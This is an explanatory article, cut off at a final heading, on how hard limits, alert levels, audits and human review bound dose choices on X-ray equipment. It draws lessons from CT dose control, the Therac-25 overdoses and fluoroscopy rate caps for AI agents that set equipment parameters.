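# Hard physical limits and learned judgment when AI agents set parameters on real equipment: lessons from radiation dose

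## How X-ray equipment sets dose, and three ways to bound the choice

An X-ray machine makes an image by sending radiation through a body and recording what comes out the other side. Each exposure requires settings for the voltage across the X-ray tube, the current through it, and the time the beam stays on. These determine how clear the image is and how much radiation the patient absorbs, and a clearer image generally requires more radiation. Computed tomography (CT), in which the tube circles the patient and a computer reconstructs slices of the body, uses the same settings and a few more.

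For most of the history of radiology, a technologist chose these values, usually by picking a protocol, the stored settings for one kind of examination. AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions (here, commands to equipment), now choose them too, on medical scanners and on laboratory machines not used on patients. *The Potential for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Health Fields* (2025), the record of a US National Academies symposium, describes a talk on agents that adapt radiotherapy to the patient as treatment goes on. It also reports one speaker's complaint that vendors' imaging systems had become less transparent just as users needed to understand them. Whoever installs an agent has to decide what will stop a bad choice, and people who work with medical radiation have decades of experience with that problem.

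### Voltage, current and time

In an X-ray tube, a high voltage drives electrons from one electrode into another, and the impact produces X-rays. The tube current, in milliamperes (mA), measures how many electrons cross per second. Multiplying the current by the exposure time in seconds gives the tube current-time product (mAs). With everything else fixed, dose is proportional to mAs. *A review on chest CT scanning parameters implemented in COVID-19 patients* cites measurements in a phantom, a test object that stands in for a body, which confirmed that dose rises linearly from 50 to 400 mAs.

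Noise is the graininess in what ought to be an even patch of the image. It falls as mAs rises, but more slowly, because X-ray photons arrive at random. A detector element that should catch 10,000 photons will catch 10,000 give or take about 100, an error of 1%. With 2,500 photons the scatter is about 50, or 2%. *Quantifying robustness of CT-ventilation biomarkers to image noise* gives the two relations side by side:

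dose ∝ mAs

noise ∝ 1/√mAs

A scan at 200 mA with a rotation time of 0.5 seconds gives 100 mAs. Cutting the current to 100 mA gives 50 mAs, which halves the dose and raises the noise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Halving the noise requires four times the dose.

Tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), sets the energy of the photons, and dose changes more steeply with it. Nagy, Tschauner and colleagues (2022), in *Paediatric CT made easy*, describe the relation as quadratic, so lowering the voltage from 120 kV to 80 kV multiplies the dose by (80/120)², or about 0.44. Lower voltage also increases the contrast between tissues. Only small patients benefit, though, because in larger ones an artefact called beam hardening spoils the image. There is no clear body-size cutoff for switching.

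Whether a given mAs value is high or low depends on the patient's size. By a formula that Nagy and colleagues use, each extra 4 cm of diameter requires double the exposure for the same noise, so a patient 16 cm thicker than another needs sixteen times as much.

### Automatic exposure control and the number on the display

Automatic exposure control (AEC) adjusts the X-ray output to the patient. In ordinary radiography, it ends the exposure once enough radiation reaches a sensor. In CT, the scanner first takes a quick positioning image that shows how strongly each part of the body blocks X-rays. AEC then varies the current along the body to keep image quality steady, using more for the shoulders and pelvis and less for the chest. The operator sets a quality target and a minimum and maximum mAs. If the minimum is too high, thin parts of the body get more dose than they need.

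Automatic exposure control (AEC) aims for a set level of image noise, and *Computed tomography dose index determination in dose modulation* points out that the user cannot tell from this target how much radiation the scanner will deliver. The dose also depends on the patient's position. A patient who lies too close to the tube casts a larger silhouette in the positioning image, so AEC raises the current as if for a larger person. If the patient lies too far away, AEC lowers the current and the image gets noisier. Nagy and colleagues put the resulting difference in exposure at up to 50%. In *Impact of additional mattresses in emergency CT on the automated patient centering*, extra mattresses under a phantom disrupted the camera-based positioning, and AEC raised the mAs by 23 to 41%, although no component had broken and nobody had asked for a higher dose. Correcting the position removed most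 of the excess.

Absorbed dose is measured in gray (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. Imaging doses are mostly given in thousandths of a gray, or milligray (mGy). A CT scanner displays an index called CTDIvol, in milligray, which is the average dose in a standard plastic cylinder, not in the patient. The cylinder is 16 cm across for heads and 32 cm for bodies, but manufacturers have differed over which to use for a child's torso. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2011) therefore recommended setting the dose warning for a young child's torso at 25 mGy on some makes of scanner and 10 mGy on others. Software that reads CTDIvol without knowing which cylinder it refers to can misjudge the dose from a child's scan by a factor of 2.5.

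### Harm from too much radiation, and from too little

High doses kill cells in large numbers and cause tissue reactions such as skin burns and hair loss, which appear only above a threshold dose. For temporary skin redness, the threshold is a skin dose of about 2,000 mGy, according to AAPM's *CT Dose Notifications and Alerts* (2014). Ordinary CT stays well below such thresholds, according to *The Measurement, Reporting, and Management of Radiation Dose in CT* (McCollough, Cody and colleagues, 2008), so the risk to worry about is cancer.

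Cancer belongs to the other class, stochastic harm, in which a higher dose makes illness more likely but not more severe. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most radiation rules, assumes that this risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. ICRP's *Information for healthcare providers* calls the assumption "prudent" and states that epidemiology alone cannot establish whether doses of around 100 mGy or below raise the public's cancer risk.

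Nobody can say for certain which patients developed cancer because of a scan. Wolfgang Weiss, then chair of the UN's scientific committee on radiation, explained why to a General Assembly committee in 2012. According to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee’s Intention to Conclude Assessment*, he said that some tissue reactions can be attributed to radiation, but that cancer cannot be unequivocally attributed to it because cancer has other possible causes and radiation leaves no biomarker. The UN summary record also lists the long delay before a cancer emerges as a reason.

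The harm from a scan is hard to detect even in a large group of patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people get cancer anyway and a scan adds one case per 2,000 patients. Among 2,000 scanned patients, we would expect 801 cases instead of 800, while chance alone moves the total by about 22 either way. Even if the background rate were known exactly, nearly four million people would have to be scanned before the excess reached twice the chance variation.

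Physicists disagree about how much this matters. In 2008, McCollough and colleagues described the risk from a CT examination as small but not zero. A later statement in Applied Radiology's *AAPM Panel Addresses Implementation of New CMS Quality Measure for CT* calls it "extremely small, perhaps negligible". In the same article, McCollough objects to multiplying a tiny risk by millions of patients to predict extra cancers, because the resulting alarm can deter people from having scans they need. A modest excess on every scan is useless, and if risk remains proportional to dose at low doses, it also does real damage that can't be detected in any individual case.

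Too little radiation also does harm, because it makes the image noisy, and noise can hide a small tumour or a faint bleed. A missed diagnosis may harm the patient far more than the extra radiation would have. Martin (2022), in slides for ICRP, warns that clinical risk is high when images are non-diagnostic. A dose display does not reveal this problem, since it shows only that the dose was low, not that the scan is too noisy to read.

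### Why patients have no dose limit

Radiation protection rests on three principles. Justification requires that an exposure do more good than harm. Optimisation keeps doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Dose limits cap the dose any one person may receive from regulated sources. The chapter *System of Radiation Protection* in the EU's radiation directive requires member states to write all three into law. *Essentials of the system of radiological protection* (Rühm, Applegate and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation as a search for the appropriate level of protection, which depends on context and so does not mean the smallest possible dose.

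The limits cover workers, such as scanner technologists, and members of the public, but not patients. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The sievert is a unit of absorbed dose adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches.

Medicine sets no dose limits for patients because they receive the benefit of the exposure as well as the risk. Limits protect people such as the neighbours of a nuclear plant, who bear a risk mainly for the benefit of others and could be worse off even if the plant does good on average. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) concludes that limits on patients "would often do more harm than good", because the illness is often more dangerous than the radiation. A limit low enough to protect a slim patient could also be too low for a readable scan of a large one. Medicine therefore relies on justification and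 optimisation, which both require somebody to decide case by case.

### Hard limit, audit and judgment

A hard limit is a bound that nobody can exceed in operation, whoever or whatever gives the command. US law contains a clear example for ordinary radiography, though not for modern CT. Under eCFR's *Radiographic equipment*, a section of the US federal regulations, a machine using automatic exposure control (AEC) at 51 kV or above must limit each exposure to either 600 mAs or 60 kilowatt-seconds of electrical energy, which are equivalent at 100 kV. The machine applies the cap during the exposure, using only the electrical output so far and no information about the patient. When the cap ends an exposure, a signal lights up and someone must reset the machine by hand before the next automatic exposure. The operator can then expose again, so the cap limits each exposure but not the total.

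Other hard limits act before the beam starts. A hardware interlock is a physical device or circuit, independent of the controlling software, that blocks operation in an unsafe state. One example from the FDA, the US regulator of X-ray equipment, prevents X-ray emission when the required filter is missing from the beam. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software where earlier machines had hardware interlocks. Some interlocks can be overridden. The federal rules describe one that blocks X-rays when the beam does not match the size of the image receptor, and they let manufacturers provide a keyed override in case the system fails, so anyone with the key can bypass the limit. The key must stay in the lock while the override is on.

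Designers have to set a hard limit loosely because it uses so little information. A ceiling high enough for an adequate image of the largest patient also permits, by the doubling rule above, sixteen times the necessary exposure for someone 16 cm thinner. The limit stops a runaway beam, but it doesn't prevent a poor choice within the allowed range.

Alert levels on CT scanners are prompts that the operator can override, not hard limits. Before a scan starts, the scanner compares the projected dose index with a stored value. AAPM's 2011 guidelines describe a notification for a single scan, set at 50 mGy for an adult torso, and a separate alert for the running total at any one place on the body. The FDA suggested setting the alert at 1,000 mGy, about half the dose at which skin injury begins. To pass an alert, the operator enters a name and confirms or changes the settings; some hospitals also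 require a password. The standard doesn't adjust for patient size, so a sensible scan of a large patient can set off a warning. AAPM's 2014 training slides explain how to switch the alerts off, and say that the values "are NOT limits" and that a medically critical scan must always be able to proceed.

An audit reviews doses after the exposures have happened. In medical imaging, it compares a facility's median dose for a type of examination with a diagnostic reference level, a benchmark drawn from other facilities. It requires dose records from a group of comparable patients, and it can reveal a habit that no single scan would show. It cannot protect the patients already in the records, and it isn't designed to catch a single enormous dose, since one among thirty barely changes the median. Vaño, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reference Levels in Medical Imaging*, rule out using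 these levels as limits or as alarms for individual patients. An audit doesn't block exposures, so an operator has nothing to override. A facility whose median exceeds the reference level has to investigate, and may find a good reason for the higher doses.

Judgment means fitting the settings to the case, mostly before the exposure, though in a long procedure it continues while the beam is on. It requires far more information than a hard limit or an audit, including the patient's size, the clinical question, and the image quality needed to answer it. Nagy and colleagues note that a head CT for a suspected bleed needs better image quality than one that only checks a shunt, a drainage tube in the brain. They also describe finding the right dose by trial. The operator reconstructs an existing scan in slices half as thick, so that each slice uses half the photons and has the noise of a half-dose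 scan. If a radiologist can still make the diagnosis, the original dose was twice what the task required, and the next scan uses 20% less. The cycle repeats until the thin slices are no longer good enough, which must be decided by someone who can tell whether an image is usable.

A supervising radiologist or physicist can overrule a technologist's judgment. Whether anyone can overrule a learned policy, a rule for choosing settings that its developers fitted to data or reward instead of writing by hand, depends on the installation. In a workflow that Brady drafted for the American College of Radiology, software loads the voltage, current and rotation time for the patient's measured size, and a technologist reviews them and adjusts them if necessary. Without that review, the policy's choice goes ahead unless a hard limit blocks it, and an audit can find a bad pattern only after many patients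 have received the dose.

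## Therac-25: software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a machine that treated tumours with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died as a result. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine and had installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from regulators' files, letters and lawsuit testimony. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official investigation, so information about how AECL wrote and tested the software is incomplete.

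### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Electrons reach only shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine puts a target in the electrons' path to produce X-rays, which travel further into the body.

The two treatments needed different equipment in the beam, and the Therac-25 carried it on a rotating turntable. In the electron position, magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe concentration. The X-ray position held the target and a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays. A third position, called field-light, held a mirror that reflected ordinary light onto the patient to show where the beam would land. The machine was never supposed to produce a beam in that position.

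The cone-shaped filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment requires about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. If the turntable is in the wrong position, that current reaches the patient as a concentrated electron beam. A normal treatment session delivers about 2 gray to the tumour. A dose of 5 gray to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 could deliver more than 100 gray to a small area in under a second.

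AECL's earlier machines had hardware to prevent this. It built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with the French company CGR by adding a computer to accelerators that already worked without one, and the original interlocks stayed in place. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked other parts of the setup. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Three microswitches still sensed the turntable's position, but they sent their signals to the computer, and the software determined whether the beam could start. The machine had an interlock system that cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but nothing outside the software checked that the beam matched the turntable.

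One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still assigned a probability of 4 in a billion to the event "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying the figure.

### Six overdoses

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman receiving treatment after breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without sweeping it, the company's engineers said no.

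Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", four times, and the machine stopped the same way each time and then locked. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a microswitch. It modified the turntable's position sensing and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

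In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine with the new modification. The staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed she was overdosed partly because of the claimed gain in safety.

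A Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, had become fast at entering prescriptions. In March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine started, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a dose of 6 monitor units, its measure of radiation delivered, out of the 202 she had requested. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she pressed P to proceed. The first dose had already burned him, and he was getting up from the table when the second struck his arm. Three weeks later, the same correction led to the same message, and the beam burned another man's face.

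The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will. The malfunction depended on how fast they edited the prescription. In January 1987, a different software fault caused a second overdose at Yakima.

| Accident | Prescribed dose | Estimated dose received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | About 2 Gy (typical session) | 150–200 Gy, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
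| Hamilton, July 1985 | About 2 Gy (typical session) | 130–170 Gy | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, December 1985 | About 2 Gy (typical session) | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Survived with minor disability after skin grafts |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 1.8 Gy | 165–250 Gy | Died after five months |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 2 Gy (typical session) | Up to about 250 Gy | Died after three weeks |
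| Yakima, January 1987 | 0.86 Gy | 80–100 Gy | Died in April 1987; already had terminal cancer |

Where the prescription is on record, patients received roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. These estimates are rough because investigators had to recreate the faults to measure the doses. At Tyler, the beam ran for about 0.3 seconds before shutting off, and the number of pulses in that time varied greatly between machines.

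### The fast edit at Tyler

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at the same time, and they exchanged information through shared variables in memory. Programmers call an error that depends on the order in which such tasks happen to run a race condition. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the one at Tyler from AECL's account to the FDA:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program stores the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and sets a flag to mark data entry as complete.
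2. A data-entry routine reads one of the two bytes, looks up the beam settings for X-rays, and starts setting the magnets that steer the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e", and returns to the bottom of the screen, which now displays electron mode.
4. A separate task reads the other byte and moves the turntable to the electron position.
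5. The program checks for edits while it sets the magnets, but only as long as a second flag is on. A mistake in the code turns that flag off after the first of several delays, so the program misses any later edit.
6. Once the magnets are set, the data-entry routine finds the completion flag on and hands over to the next stage. It never looks up the settings for electrons.

The beam current was now set for X-rays while the turntable was positioned for electrons, and the program did not compare the two settings. The completion flag was also misleading. It showed only that the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen, and it stayed on while the operator went back to make changes.

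Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

### The counter at Yakima

Before the second Yakima overdose, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. The "set" command should then have moved it to the treatment position. Meanwhile, a setup routine ran several hundred times as it waited for everything to be ready.

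On each pass the routine added 1 to a variable, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to 0 after 255 and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes, and the full beam came on with a mirror in its path where the target should have been.

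Ordinary testing would probably have missed this fault. If commands fall at random among the passes, about one in 256 lands on the pass that triggers it, so a tester who tried 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on every pass.

These two explanations cover three of the six accidents. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the overdoses at Marietta and Hamilton or the first one at Yakima, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima.

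### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, looked for the fault on his Therac-20. The centre taught students on the machine, and whenever a new class started, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, then ran without trouble for months. Borger found that the blown fuses were associated with certain ways of editing the screen, and he traced the problem to the Tyler bug. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the circuits that monitored the electron beam kept the beam from turning on.

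The same programming error led to blown fuses on a machine with independent hardware protection and to two deaths on a machine without it. The error alone was therefore not enough to injure anyone, and the hardware had kept it from causing harm for years before anybody knew it existed.

The comparison between the Therac-20 and Therac-25 is limited because the machines also differed in other ways, including the design of the accelerator, and there are no figures for how often the fault arose on each. Leveson and Turner trace only the Tyler fault to the Therac-20, so we can't tell from this history whether the Therac-20's interlocks would have stopped the Yakima overflow.

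The Therac-20's protection also helped to hide the bug. Fuses had been blowing in Chicago ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had connected this with the software. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. If nobody investigates why an interlock trips, the fault can remain, and engineers can copy it into a machine that lacks the interlock.

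### A circuit that stops the beam after one pulse

AECL's first remedy for the Tyler fault was an April 1986 letter telling clinics to disable the cursor-up key by removing its cap and fixing the switch open with electrical tape. The letter didn't describe the defect or the danger, and the FDA demanded a new one. The permanent plan went through five revisions and wasn't finished until July 1987. It corrected both known bugs, replaced the cryptic error messages, and added hardware that could stop the beam without the software.

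The most important addition was the single-pulse shutdown. The accelerator produced radiation in short pulses, and sensors called ion chambers measured them. Under the old design, the machine cut the high voltage only after three high readings in a row. That took about 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a lethal dose. The new circuit blocked further pulses after a single reading above a fixed threshold. Only administrative staff could reset it, so an operator could no longer clear the stop by pressing P.

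AECL also fitted the turntable with a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose reading changes with the turntable's angle, so operators could see the turntable's position separately from the microswitches. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator requested an independent position interlock that November, before the Tyler accidents. AECL didn't install one at the time. The final plan also blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.

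The turntable needed its own interlock because the single-pulse circuit depended on the ion chambers, and no ion chamber was in the beam when the turntable was in the field-light position. An AECL manager said the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if they had been installed in time. The FDA still insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable as well.

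The case for independent protection rests on how failures combine:

P(overdose) = P(controller commands it) × P(protection fails when the controller does)

A separate circuit that fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act would cut the risk of an overdose a thousandfold. If the protection is part of the controlling program, one mistake can both cause the overdose and disable the check, so the check may be almost certain to fail when it is needed. At Yakima, the routine that allowed treatment to go ahead also turned off the position check.

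Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL reached its "five orders of magnitude" by combining the failure rate of a microswitch with those of other interlocks, ignoring the software they shared.

Independent protection also works against faults that nobody has found. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that his centre could not possibly find all the ways the software might fail. A circuit with a fixed threshold responds to the pulse itself, whether the command came from a typing error, a race condition or another controller. Synchrotrons, which are large research accelerators, have safety systems separate from their control software for the same reason.

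The same simplicity limits what the circuit can catch. Therac-25 users also reported problems that caused underdoses of 10 to 30% in both modes. A circuit that reacts only to high pulses would not stop those treatments, even though too little radiation can leave a tumour alive.

### What the rules now require

The international standard for treatment accelerators, IEC 60601-2-1, dates from 1981, before the Therac-25 went on sale. The current edition, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), sets limits beyond which interlocks must prevent, interrupt or end irradiation. It applies to machines whose software selects the treatment settings, and it now covers adaptive radiotherapy, including real-time adaptation.

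The standard also covers only machines with maximum dose rates between 0.001 and 1 gray per second, partly because the dose a patient receives before a shutdown takes effect depends on the rate. A delay of 0.3 seconds lets through 0.3 gray at 1 gray per second, whereas a similar delay at Tyler let through at least 165 gray.

State rules in the US are more specific about dose monitoring. The Iowa Legislature's *Therapeutic radiation machines* (2026) requires accelerators made after July 1997 to have at least two dose meters. These must have independent power supplies, or the failure of any shared parts must stop the beam. Each monitoring system must be able to end treatment by itself, and a malfunction in one must not affect the other. Interlocks must prevent the machine from producing electrons with X-ray accessories in place, and a defect in the interlock system must stop the machine. Staff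 may not treat anyone when the camera or intercom isn't working, which was the situation at Tyler.

Iowa's rules also limit how much excess radiation a patient can receive. A secondary dose monitor must stop the beam by the time it has counted 15% or 40 monitor units more than the operator selected. For machines that could, in a fault, exceed ten times their specified maximum dose rate, a further device must hold the rate to twice that maximum and end irradiation once the excess dose passes 4 gray. Under that cutoff, a patient prescribed 1.8 gray, as in the Tyler accident, could still receive 5.8 gray, which is more than three times the intended dose but far less than the 165 to 250 gray of the accident.

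Modern machines also have successors to the single-pulse shutdown. *Acceptance procedure for the linear accelerator component of the 1.5 T MRI‐linac* describes tests of an accelerator combined with an MRI scanner. The machine has a second, independent ion chamber and interrupts the beam if the two dose readings disagree or the dose per pulse is wrong. The testers also measured how much the dose distribution could change while the beam stayed just inside the interrupt tolerances, which they could not have learned by only checking that an interlock trips.

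### Where "keep the interlocks" falls short

Leveson and Turner recommend keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, but they also warn against blaming the accidents on a single bug or on software alone. Other causes they list include AECL's failure to follow up reports and its unrealistic risk assessments. The physicist at the Tyler hospital said that, after the first accident there, AECL staff told him they knew of no overdoses by the Therac-25. The company had investigated one in Hamilton months earlier. Interlocks might have saved patients, and so might honest disclosure of the earlier overdose.

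The Therac-25's hardware had design faults too. A single bad connection to the microswitches could give the computer an ambiguous turntable position. The plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was far out of place, which produced a second false signal. At Tyler, the display showed too low a dose because the beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers. A separate protective circuit with the same sensors could have failed in the same way unless its designers had allowed for saturation.

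The machine stopped during the accidents, but operators could restart it too easily. Leveson and Turner quote one operator's testimony that malfunction messages were common and mostly had nothing to do with patient safety. She had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose was either too high or too low, but the manual did not explain this. Because operators could press P to restart the machine up to five times after a "treatment pause", the pause worked like an alert level, and pressing the key had become routine.

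In November 1985, Canada's regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have forced a full reset. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. At Tyler, a single retry was enough to hit the patient with the beam again. Iowa's rules still let operators restart after an interruption without reselecting the settings, but once the machine has terminated a treatment, they must reset it and enter a new dose.

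In *The Therac-25*, a short 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) found that engineers in many industries still replaced hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. She criticised the FDA for putting more emphasis on reporting accelerator accidents than on preventing them. The article gives no accident rates, so it can't establish whether radiotherapy has become safer overall. The detailed requirements for independent dose monitoring suggest that regulators learned part of the lesson, at least for treatment accelerators.

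Leveson also objects to the continued use of calculated failure probabilities. Her counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began, and none of the submarines it covered in the following 54 years. The programme also included other measures, so that record can't show how much the ban on probabilities contributed.

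Leveson considers the Therac-25 unusual because its two known faults were coding errors. Almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program correctly follows an unsafe specification. An independent interlock can prevent those accidents when better code would not, but only if its designers have recognised the hazard and set the threshold low enough to stop it.

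## Fluoroscopy: a legal cap on dose rate and none on total dose

Fluoroscopy is live X-ray imaging. An X-ray tube sends a beam through the patient continuously or in rapid pulses, and a monitor shows the inside of the body while the doctor works. Doctors use it to steer thin tubes called catheters through blood vessels, open a narrowed artery with a balloon, block a bleeding vessel, or burn away heart tissue that causes an abnormal rhythm. On many machines, a C-shaped arm holds the tube on one side of the patient and the image receptor on the other. A long procedure can need the beam on for an hour or more, often through the same patch of skin.

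US law sets a hard limit for these machines, but it limits how fast the radiation arrives and not how much arrives in total.

### What the rule caps

FDA's *Fluoroscopic equipment* (2026), section 1020.32 of the federal radiation rules, states the limit in terms of air kerma. X-rays knock electrons loose as they pass through air, and air kerma is the kinetic energy those electrons receive per kilogram of air. It is measured in grays, as absorbed dose is, but it describes the beam at a point in open air, not the energy a patient's tissue absorbs.

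In normal use, a machine made since May 1995 must be unable to exceed 88 mGy per minute. This figure comes from an older limit of 10 roentgens per minute, which the FDA converted without rounding up so as not to loosen it. Manufacturers may add a high-level control with a cap of 176 mGy per minute. It works only while the operator holds it down, and a continuous sound shows that it is on. Older machines have no cap while their high-level control is on. In every live mode, the machine produces X-rays only while the operator presses a switch, usually a pedal.

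The cap doesn't apply while the machine records images for later viewing. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), a US advisory body, published a report on these procedures, and its *Executive Summary* puts the dose rate for recorded images at 10 to 100 times the rate for live ones. With a typical live rate of 20 mGy per minute, the recording rate would be 200 to 2,000 mGy per minute, though a recording normally lasts only a few seconds.

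The FDA has struggled to write this exemption. Its proposed revision, *Electronic Products; Performance Standard for Diagnostic X-Ray Systems and Their Major Components* (2002), noted that a hospital could escape the cap by attaching a videotape recorder, even if nobody ever used the tape. The revision would have ended the exemption for such recorders. The final rule in the Federal Register (2005) dropped the idea because digital recorders could do the same job and experts did not agree on a maximum rate for recording. The cap on live imaging had already led some doctors to use bursts of recording, which had no cap, to get the picture they needed. Some radiologists had also asked for a mode that would allow 10 to 15 seconds of viewing at a higher rate, and warned that without it doctors would keep using recording this way.

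### An hour at the cap

At the normal cap, an hour of beam gives

88 mGy/min × 60 min = 5,280 mGy, or about 5.3 Gy

at the measuring point. The high-level cap allows 10.6 Gy. FDA's *Avoidance of Serious X-Ray-Induced Skin Injuries to Patients During Fluoroscopically-Guided Procedures* (1994) lists typical skin doses at which injuries appear. The table sets some of them beside the beam time needed to reach them, treating air kerma as if it were skin dose and assuming that the beam never moves.

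| Injury | Typical threshold | When it appears | At 20 mGy/min (usual rate) | At 88 mGy/min (normal cap) | At 176 mGy/min (high-level cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, passing redness (erythema) | 2 Gy | Hours | 100 min | 23 min | 11 min |
| Temporary hair loss | 3 Gy | 3 weeks | 150 min | 34 min | 17 min |
| Main erythema | 6 Gy | 10 days | 5 h | 68 min | 34 min |
| Skin peels and weeps | 15 Gy | 4 weeks | 12.5 h | 2.8 h | 85 min |
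| Skin dies (necrosis) | 18 Gy | Over 10 weeks | 15 h | 3.4 h | 1.7 h |

Most procedures run well below the cap. The FDA put typical skin dose rates at 20 to 50 mGy per minute, but at 50 the dose still reaches 2 Gy in 40 minutes. The thresholds vary with the patient, the part of the body, and whether the dose comes in one session or several.

The measuring point is not the patient's skin. On a C-arm machine, inspectors measure the rate 30 cm in front of the image receptor. Suppose the tube is 100 cm from the receptor, which puts the measuring point 70 cm from the tube. If the patient's back is only 50 cm from the tube, the beam is more concentrated there, by the square of the ratio of the distances:

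88 mGy/min × (70/50)² ≈ 172 mGy/min

An hour at the normal cap would then bring 10.3 Gy to the skin. Radiation scattered back from the patient adds more, which air kerma doesn't include. The FDA acknowledged that a compliant machine could display a rate above the legal maximum, because the display refers to a point closer to the skin. It had based the cap on what the receptor needs for an adequate image, not on what skin can tolerate.

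A hard limit restricts only the variable it measures, over the period it covers. The fluoroscopy rule limits the dose rate at one point in space at any given moment. It doesn't limit the number of minutes, so it doesn't limit the total dose. A cap on the total for each procedure would leave a similar gap, because patients may have more than one procedure. *Thoracic Radionecrosis Following Repeated Cardiac Catheterization* describes a patient whose skin and bone died through the chest wall after far more than 25 Gy. Even a lifetime total would be the wrong variable for burns, since 10 Gy on one patch of skin does more damage than 10 Gy spread over five patches.

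### The burns of the 1990s

*Radiation-induced Skin Injuries from Fluoroscopy* (Shope, 1995) collects 26 injuries reported to the FDA between January 1992 and October 1995. Twelve followed catheter ablation, which burns away heart tissue. The most seriously injured patients needed skin grafts. Shope thought other injuries had very probably gone unreported.

One patient, a 40-year-old man, had two rounds of coronary imaging, a balloon procedure and bypass surgery on a single day in March 1990. His back turned red about a month later and peeled a week after that. By late summer it looked like a healed burn with a small ulcer near the centre. The skin then kept breaking down for more than a year, and he needed a graft of 12 by 10 cm. Nobody had recorded the dose. Shope inferred from the damage that it had probably exceeded 20 Gy, and the beam had been on for an estimated two hours or more.

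These cases can't show how many burns came from machines operating within the cap. Most hospitals declined to give the FDA further details, often because they feared lawsuits, and many had kept no record of beam time. One hospital kept good records for a patient with liver and bile duct disease. In a single session, the patient had 187 minutes of fluoroscopy and received an estimated 1,536 roentgens at the skin, or about 13.5 Gy. That averages 72 mGy per minute, below the normal cap. The beam moved during the session, so no single patch of skin necessarily received the full dose. The patient died two days after the last of several procedures, too soon to tell whether the skin would have broken down.

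Most of the doctors had not known how large the doses could be, and the FDA sent two warnings in September 1994. The agency pointed out that the worst injuries take weeks to appear, by which time the doctor may no longer be seeing the patient. A doctor who never sees the mild reactions gets no hint that the doses are high until a patient has a severe reaction.

### Displays and follow-up in place of a cap

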